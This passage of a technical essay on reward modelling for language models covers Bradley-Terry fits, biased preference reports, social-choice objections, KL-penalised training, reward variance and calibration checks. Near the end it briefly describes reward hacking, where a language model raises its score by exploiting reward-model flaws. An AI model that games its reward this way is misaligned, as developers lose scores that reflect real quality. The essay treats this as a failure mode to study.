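| Two standard deviations below the mean reward | 49.1% |
| One standard deviation below | 48.3% |
| Mean | 48.2% |
| One standard deviation above | 42.3% |
| Two standard deviations above | 28.4% |

Xiao and colleagues had earlier compared 21 combinations on four models, with 200 candidates per prompt, and found that rejecting a response two standard deviations below the mean usually worked best. Training on best-against-worst pairs produced the lowest training loss but a worse-performing model, so they suspect overfitting.

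Their practical recipe is to choose the best of all the candidates and reject the worst of five random ones. Results improved steadily as the number of candidates grew to 200, except for a slight drop at the end for one model. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for two standard deviations below the mean, but for normally distributed rewards it averages only 1.2 standard deviations below. Since one standard deviation below works nearly as well as two, the exact position may not matter much.

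Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, ran a cleaner test of the labels. For each prompt, they paired one response from Gemma 2 9B with one from Mistral 7B. Training Llama 3.2 1B on a reward model's choice of winner raised its win rate from 14.2% to 20.0%. Training it with Gemma always labeled the winner lowered its win rate to 10.3%, although the reward model had also preferred Gemma's response in about 70% of pairs. The model trained on these fixed labels also picked up Gemma's style, such as its greater use of emojis. The ratio formula predicts this, because the fixed labels reward whatever distinguishes Gemma from Mistral. The effect was much smaller for Llama 2 7B, whose win rate rose from 12.6% to 14.1% with the reward model's labels and to 13.3% with the fixed ones.

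Huang and Goyal also propose dividing the reward gap by a measure of how different the two responses are. Across their training sets, this ratio correlated at 0.59 with improvement on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the reward gap alone. Other studies disagree about the best gap. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) found only small differences for a model that handles images and text, with average scores of 61.0 for the largest gaps, 60.8 for random ones and 60.0 for the smallest. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) reports better results from selecting pairs by difficulty than by margin.

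None of these results measures the bias that coarsening causes in the estimated strengths, because win rates combine the effects of label quality, imitation of the chosen responses and the optimiser's behaviour. The decline that Xiao and colleagues found looks like an optimisation problem, since a wider reward gap should make the direction of each label more reliable. The drop with fixed labels comes from the target, because the response pairs were the same. Researchers could test for bias directly by training reward models on pairs selected by different rules, then comparing the predicted preference rates with new votes on random pairs.

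### When judges disagree and each gives one comparison

Suppose half the judges rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Each answer then beats each of the others half the time. Judges who rank the answers at random would produce the same win rates. If an experimenter fixes the pairs in advance and each judge reports one comparison, no method can distinguish the divided population from the random one, however many judges there are.

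This is true of any two equally large groups with opposite scores. If one group's score gap between two answers is d and the other's is −d, the share that prefers the first answer is

$$\tfrac12\sigma(d)+\tfrac12\sigma(-d)=\tfrac12.$$

Single comparisons among four or fewer options are generally not enough to recover two groups that each follow a Bradley-Terry model. With K options, there are 2(K − 1) score gaps and one group size to estimate, but single comparisons provide only K(K − 1)/2 probabilities. Four options give seven unknowns and six probabilities. With five or more options, the count no longer rules out recovering the groups, but single comparisons still can't detect two equal-sized groups with opposite preferences.

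In the three-answer example, a second comparison from each judge can distinguish the divided population from one that ranks at random. Of the judges who prefer A to B, all also prefer B to C in the divided population, compared with a third in the random one.

Coarsening can also help. If each judge reports only that they prefer their first choice to their second, the divided population produces only "A over B" and "C over B", while the random one produces all six reports equally often. An analyst who knows the reporting rule can tell the two populations apart from one report per judge. A standard Bradley-Terry fit would not reveal the division and would rank B last, because B never wins.

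Single comparisons also don't record how strongly each judge prefers one option. Suppose 70% of judges find A better by one unit of score and 30% find B better by four units. If the units mean the same for everyone, B's average score is half a unit higher. But if each judge chooses with Bradley-Terry probabilities, A wins 73% of the time in the larger group and 2% in the smaller one, or 51.7% overall, so the reward model ranks A first. Even if the smaller group preferred B by 40 units, A would still win 51.2% of the time.

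Asking each judge the same question more than once would reveal the groups. If each judge answered twice independently, 37% would choose A both times, compared with 27% if all judges had the same 51.7% preference. Three independent answers per judge are enough to recover the sizes of two groups and each group's preference rate, because the first three moments determine a distribution with two values. But real judges remember their answers, so a study would need related questions and a model that links them. It would still need to assume that a unit of score means the same to everyone.

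A reward model that ignores such differences ranks the options by their Borda counts, the sums of their win rates, if every pair appears equally often and each option has its own free score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) credits this result to Siththaranjan and colleagues. It follows from the Bradley-Terry equations, in which each option's expected wins must equal its actual wins. When all pairs are equally common, an option with a higher score has more expected wins, so ranking by score gives the same order as ranking by total wins.

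The answer with the highest Borda count may not be the one most judges rank first. Suppose 55% of judges rank three answers A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. Then A beats each rival 55% to 45%, but every judge prefers B to C, so B's win rates add up to 1.45 and A's to 1.10. The reward model puts B first, although most judges put A first. B is arguably a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last.

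### The objection from social choice

Social choice theory studies how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. Ge and colleagues apply two of its standards to reward models. *Pareto optimality* requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, the reward model scores it higher. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires that if some available reward function ranks every pair as the majority does, training produces a reward function with that same ranking.

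They consider rewards that are a weighted sum of a response's features, as when developers train only the last layer of a network. They prove that the Bradley-Terry loss fails both standards, and that convex losses in general do too under mild conditions. Both results hold even when every judge ranks every response and all pairs count equally.

The construction is easiest to follow for the Bradley-Terry loss. Responses a, b and c have two features, with values (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Each has a near-copy, a′, b′ or c′, with slightly less of the first feature, and c′ also has a tiny bit more of the second. Suppose 60% of judges rank the responses a, a′, b, b′, c′, c and 40% rank them c′, c, b′, b, a′, a, so everyone prefers c′ to c.

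The judges split 60 to 40 for a over b, b over c and a over c, so the best-fitting scores for these three are evenly spaced. The fit produces this spacing with a positive weight on the first feature and almost no weight on the second. Because c′ has less of the first feature than c, it scores lower, even though every judge prefers it to c. The two are so similar that correcting their order would barely reduce the loss, and the change in weights would worsen the fit for the other pairs. A large enough weight on the second feature would reproduce the majority's entire ranking, so the fit also fails the majority standard.

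Ge and colleagues show that replacing individual votes with majority verdicts can guarantee pairwise majority consistency for these linear rewards, but that no linear rule based only on majorities can guarantee Pareto optimality. They therefore design a rule that starts from Copeland's method and adds unanimous preferences as constraints.

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* offers a defence of current practice. It assumes that exactly one labeller compares each pair of responses to a prompt. Every win rate is then 0 or 1, so an option's Borda count equals its number of majority wins, which is its Copeland score. If the recorded votes contain no cycle, a Bradley-Terry fit with a free score for each response returns their order. (The top response never loses, so its score grows without limit, and only the order is meaningful.)

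This answers the objection for the recorded votes, but not for the population the voters came from. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 60% prefer B to C. If a different random person judges each pair, the three votes match all three majorities only 22% of the time and form a cycle 24% of the time. In the remaining 54%, the fit matches the votes but returns an order that is wrong for the population.

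The assumption also requires a comparison of every pair. If the data contain only one pair per prompt, each prompt meets it trivially, and the theorem guarantees only that the scores match the label's order. The theorem doesn't address the harder problem of training a reward model, because it lets each score vary freely, while a reward model shares its parameters across prompts. With shared parameters, a linear reward model can reverse even a unanimous preference, as the example from Ge and colleagues shows.

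*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* proposes training on one majority label per pair instead of on every label. If the scores are unconstrained and every pair is compared, this reproduces Copeland's method. It should also work for coarsened data when the majorities are right, because it ignores the distorted margins. But it treats a 51% majority the same as a unanimous one, and it needs several labels per pair.

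## Deciding whether a correct order is enough

A reward model can rank responses correctly and still get the gaps between their scores wrong. Whether this matters depends on how the developer uses the scores.

The least demanding use is *best-of-n sampling*, in which a language model writes n responses to a prompt and the user receives the one with the highest score. Any change that keeps the scores in order leaves the choice the same, whereas other uses need more than the order. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested 113 reward models on choosing the best of 16 responses. In its benchmark, a reward model usually has to find the one correct response among four. Accuracy on the benchmark correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses on seven other tasks.

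| Use | What has to be right | Harmless changes to the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Best of n responses to one prompt | Which response comes first | Any increasing transformation, even a different one for each prompt |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty | Gaps between responses | Adding a constant for each prompt |
| Comparing language models by average reward | Gaps, in the same units for every prompt | Adding a constant for each prompt, or multiplying all scores by one positive number |
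| Accepting or rejecting by a threshold | Which side of the threshold each score is on | Only those that move no score across the threshold |

### The case for aiming only at the order

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only has to be *order-consistent*, meaning that it ranks any two responses as the true reward does. The learned reward is then an increasing function of the true one, so the same response maximises both. On this view, predicting exact win rates, as Bradley-Terry models are trained to do, is a harder task than necessary, and the bias from rank-dependent coarsening would often do no harm.

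Sun and colleagues prove that if annotators are reliable enough, a reward model that almost always agrees with them also tends to agree with the true order. But the guarantee is too weak for human labels. If the model disagrees with a share e of the labels, its guaranteed agreement with the true order is at most 1 − 4√e, which exceeds the 50% expected from guessing only when e is below 1.6%. Even the cleanest labels in their experiments had an error rate of 5%.

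The experiments are better evidence, with over 12,000 runs across six language models, two datasets and simulated annotators who mislabeled 5% to 38% of pairs. Sun and colleagues compared Bradley-Terry with a classifier that sees one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. The classifier generally did better, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Reinforcement learning would have taken too much computation, so every run used the reward model to pick the best of 500 responses, which is the use for which a correct order is enough.

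The classifier's score estimates a response's overall win rate, which is misleading on coarsened data when some responses face easier opponents than others. The main experiments avoided this problem by pairing responses at random.

### Training with a penalty

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer usually maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. The penalty is a weight β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models. For one prompt, the quantity to maximise is

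$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

where the probabilities π(y) add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the standard solution. Setting the derivative for each π(y) to zero makes $r(y)-\beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ the same for every response, so

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write A, B or C, whose strengths are 14, 5 and 1, and β is 1. Rewards are logarithms of strengths, so the optimal probabilities are proportional to the strengths. The other two rows use the biased strengths in place of the true ones.

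| Source of the rewards | Gap, A to B | Gap, B to C | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True strengths | 1.03 | 1.61 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| First-and-second reports | 0.92 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| First-and-last reports | 1.95 | 1.85 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Best-of-n sampling would choose A in all three cases. But a language model trained on the first-and-second rewards would write C, the worst response, 18% of the time instead of 5%. The first-and-last rewards exaggerate the gaps between responses, which acts much like weakening the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training on them gives a higher average true reward than training on the true rewards (2.46 against 2.25), but almost doubles the divergence from the starting model (0.63 against 0.35).

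Changing the penalty weight β can therefore undo part of the distortion. The solution depends only on r/β, so if a reporting rule multiplies every reward gap by the same factor, multiplying β by that factor restores the right probabilities. This always works when there are only two responses. It also works when one response is preferred and the others are equally good. For example, if pairing the best of 16 responses with the worst turns odds of 2 to 1 into 16 to 1, the reward gap is four times too large, and multiplying β by four corrects it.

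Adjusting β doesn't work when the gaps change by different factors. In the example, lowering β to 0.66 brings A back to 70% under the first-and-second rewards, but C still gets 12% instead of the correct 5%. Raising β to 1.71 brings A back to 70% under the first-and-last rewards, but C still gets 8%. No value of β gets all three probabilities right in either case.

A single β also has to work for every prompt. Suppose one prompt has responses with strengths of 2, 1 and 1, and another has responses with strengths of 14, 1 and 1. First-and-second reports lower the favourite's odds against each rival from 2 to 1.5 on the first prompt, and from 14 to 7.5 on the second. A β of 0.585 corrects the odds on the first prompt but makes those on the second 31 instead of 14. Correcting the second prompt requires a β of 0.763.

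The distortion matters less when β is small or very large. With a β of 0.1, all three sets of rewards make the optimal model choose A more than 99.9% of the time, and with a very large β, the optimal model stays close to the reference model whichever set is used.

### Accurate scores that vary too little

Developers often stop training well before the language model reaches this optimum, so the speed of improvement also matters. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a correct order doesn't guarantee fast progress. Training raises the probability of responses that score above average and lowers that of the rest. If the language model's likely responses all have nearly the same score, each update changes little.

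How quickly training can raise the expected reward depends on the *reward variance* $V$, the variance of the scores over responses drawn from the language model. As $V$ shrinks, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as $V^{-1/3}$. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore make training arbitrarily slow if its reward variance is low enough, and a much less accurate one can be faster.

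To test this, Razin and colleagues treated an existing reward model as the true reward and used it to label the training data. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of responses from UltraFeedback and from the language model they were about to train, Pythia 2.8B. They made a sixth reward model by shrinking the gaps between the true rewards without changing their order, and put all the rewards on a common scale.

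| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on Pythia's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Pythia's responses only | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback responses only | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| True order, compressed gaps | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. For the first couple of epochs, one of the learned rewards worked better than the true reward. After one epoch, the improvement correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers built to show the problem. Accuracy matters more as training continues, because the true reward eventually levels off or falls when the learned one is wrong.

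First-and-second reports create this problem by shrinking the gaps between rewards. If A, B and C are equally likely, the variance is 1.18 for the true rewards, 0.25 for rewards learned from first-and-second reports, and 2.40 for rewards learned from first-and-last reports. Putting all the scores on a common scale corrects the average variance, but the gaps for some prompts can still be too small relative to those for others.

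Other training runs confirm that benchmark accuracy does not reliably predict training results. Malik and colleagues used each of 17 reward models to train the same language model, which started with an average score of 54.1 on nine tasks. Suitable reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similar results, close to the 60.3 that DPO achieved. Reward models built from a different base model did much worse, even with top benchmark scores. In *R-Align* (2026), two reward models had similar accuracy, but one steadily improved a language model while the other made its performance collapse. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a small reward model encouraged longer answers, and higher benchmark accuracy did not always lead to better results.

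Some of these failures reflect *reward hacking* rather than badly sized gaps. In reward hacking, a language model raises its score by exploiting a flaw in the reward model. A reward model can rank ordinary test responses correctly and still overrate the unusual ones that the language model learns to produce during training.

### Trade-offs across prompts

Errors in the gaps between rewards can also change which of two language models scores higher. Suppose two prompts each have responses A, B and C with strengths of 14, 5 and 1. Model X gives A on the first prompt and C on the second, while model Y gives B on both. The true rewards add up to 2.64 for X and 3.22 for Y. But the first-and-second rewards add up to 1.15 for X and 0.47 for Y, and the first-and-last rewards add up to 3.79 for X and 3.69 for Y. X scores higher under both sets of rewards, even though each set orders the responses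 correctly on each prompt.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that, even without coarsening, no method can always find the best language model if its only data is which response won each comparison. Suppose one model is better on a medical question and another is better on a style question. A developer who cares more about medicine and one who cares more about style would report identical comparisons. Any method would choose the same model for both, so one would get the wrong model.

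Bradley-Terry estimates the size of an improvement from how often people prefer the improved response. But fixing a spelling mistake and removing dangerous medical advice might both produce a response that nearly everyone prefers to the original. The win rates would then be the same, although the second improvement matters far more. Correcting the bias from coarsening would restore the true win rates, but they still wouldn't measure how much each improvement matters.

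Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one response with another. They collected over 25,000 answers, and the labellers said each took roughly 6% to 10% longer than a plain comparison. In each of 401 test cases, two language models differed on only three prompts, so the labellers could also say which model they preferred overall. Training on the amounts selected a model the labeller liked at least as much as the alternative 90% of the time, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. This is good evidence that the amounts contain useful information, although the same labellers named the amounts and judged the models.

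The gains in full training were less clear. On held-out pairs, the two methods picked the preferred response about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). When Whitfill and Slocum weighted the pairs by willingness to pay, the rates were 56.7% and 52.8%. DPO did better on pairs that differed only in style.

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, consider a language model that has m strategies for answering and can't always identify which one suits a query. They show that for any training method that uses only comparisons, there are cases where the resulting model is worse than the best achievable one by a factor that grows like √m. This holds even with unlimited, error-free comparisons.

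An example with two strategies shows the cause. Suppose three kinds of query are equally common and the model can't tell them apart. Direct answers are worth 1, 1 and 0 on the three kinds, while careful answers are worth 0.9 on each. Judges prefer the direct answer on two of the three kinds, but careful answers are worth 2.7 in total and direct ones only 2.

Judges' inconsistency can reveal the size of their preferences, but this depends on how usefulness relates to strength. If usefulness is the logarithm of strength, as in reward models, win rates determine the gaps on every prompt. If usefulness is the strength itself, multiplying all the values on one prompt by ten makes that prompt ten times as important without changing the comparisons. The worst-case loss then grows linearly with m, but adding on the order of log² m numerical ratings is enough to keep it within a constant factor.

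These are worst cases, and Zhao and colleagues give only indirect evidence of how often they occur. They used Gemini 2.0 Pro in place of a human annotator and asked it, for 50 questions, to choose between two correct answers, one of which reconsidered earlier steps. It usually preferred the one that didn't. The test shows how comparisons can penalise careful reasoning, but because both answers were correct, it can't show how much that reasoning would have helped.

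### Thresholds

When a decision depends on a threshold, an error in the scale can make the decision wrong. Suppose a company sends an automatic answer only if the reward model predicts that at least 85% of people would prefer it to a standard reply, C. The true figures are 93% for A and 83% for B, so only A should pass. With first-and-second rewards, the predictions are 76% and 56%, so both fail. With first-and-last rewards, they are 98% and 86%, so both pass.

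*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of such errors in a simulation. A language model predicted the outcomes of a robot's push, and the robot went ahead if the predicted probability of an accident was below a threshold. The researchers then trained the model further on comparisons in which a truthful judge said which of two described outcomes was closer to what had happened. An outcome can win many such comparisons without ever occurring. Bradley-Terry training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never occurred under the same conditions.

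With the old threshold, the robot refused too many safe pushes, which lowered utility by 3.2 percentage points per decision compared with a model trained on the same comparisons using a likelihood that included the judge's rule. Under new conditions, the loss was 1.3 to 1.8 points. Choosing a new threshold eliminated this loss, so the model had largely kept the order of the risks but lost their scale. However, choosing a new threshold requires data on how often accidents happen, which the comparisons were meant to replace. The average loss also fell below one point when the researchers excluded physically impossible outcomes.

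### Checks on a finished reward model

The most basic check is to measure accuracy both on random pairs and on pairs selected like the training data. Pukdee and colleagues define accuracy relative to a chosen distribution of test responses, and that choice can hide a serious error. Suppose a reward model correctly puts A first but reverses B and C. On first-and-second reports, it matches 71.3% of the votes, compared with 71.7% for the correct order, because B and C are rarely compared with each other. On random pairs, it matches 61%, compared with 83% for the correct order.

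For reinforcement learning, the random pairs should come from the language model the developer plans to train. Razin and colleagues found that reward models worked poorly when they had high accuracy on UltraFeedback responses but low accuracy on the language model's own. The same sample also shows whether the scores vary enough.

Accuracy doesn't measure the size of the gaps, so the next check is *calibration*. Among pairs where the reward model predicts a 70% win rate, the favoured response should win about 70% of the votes. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, found that reward models' calibration was strongly but not perfectly correlated with their benchmark accuracy.

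A simple test is to fit

$$\text{win rate}=\sigma(a\times\text{gap}+b)$$

to half of the test pairs and measure the remaining error on the other half. *WildReward* (2026) uses this method, called Platt scaling, and reports an average error of less than 3% for its reward model. The fitted slope a is useful in itself. On random pairs, unbiased rewards should give a slope of 1 and a b of 0. With b fixed at 0 and each pair equally common, the slope would be about 1.85 for the first-and-second rewards and 0.69 for the first-and-last ones. A slope above 1 means that the gaps are generally too small, and a slope below 1 means that they are too large, although overfitting can also make them too large.

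| Pair | True win rate | First-and-second rewards | After rescaling | First-and-last rewards | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 74% | 71% | 84% | 88% | 79% |
| A over C | 93% | 76% | 89% | 98% | 93% |
| B over C | 83% | 56% | 61% | 86% | 78% |

Rescaling repairs most of the error in the first-and-last rewards, but the first-and-second rewards still badly underestimate B against C. Good average calibration can hide such errors when some predictions are too high and others too low. If a model predicts 70% for equal numbers of coding and poetry prompts, but the true rates are 60% and 80%, it looks calibrated overall. Calibration is therefore worth checking separately for each kind of prompt.

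RewardBench 2 includes another test of the gaps between scores, using 102 prompts with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should leave a larger gap between right and wrong answers than among the right ones. The reward model with the best overall score got 81 on this part, while some with lower overall scores got about 90.

Finally, the developer should collect repeated labels on a small set of random pairs, with different people judging the same pair. Suppose the reward model predicts that 75% of people will prefer a particular response in each of 200 pairs. Single votes would favor that response about 75% of the time whether every pair splits 75 to 25, or half the pairs split evenly and the other half are unanimous. With two votes per pair, the judges would agree on 62.5% of pairs in the first case and 75% in the second, and 200 pairs would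 usually be enough to detect that difference.

Repeated labels also show how accurate a reward model can be. If every pair splits 74 to 26, two judges agree 62% of the time, and even a perfect reward model can't predict more than 74% of individual votes.
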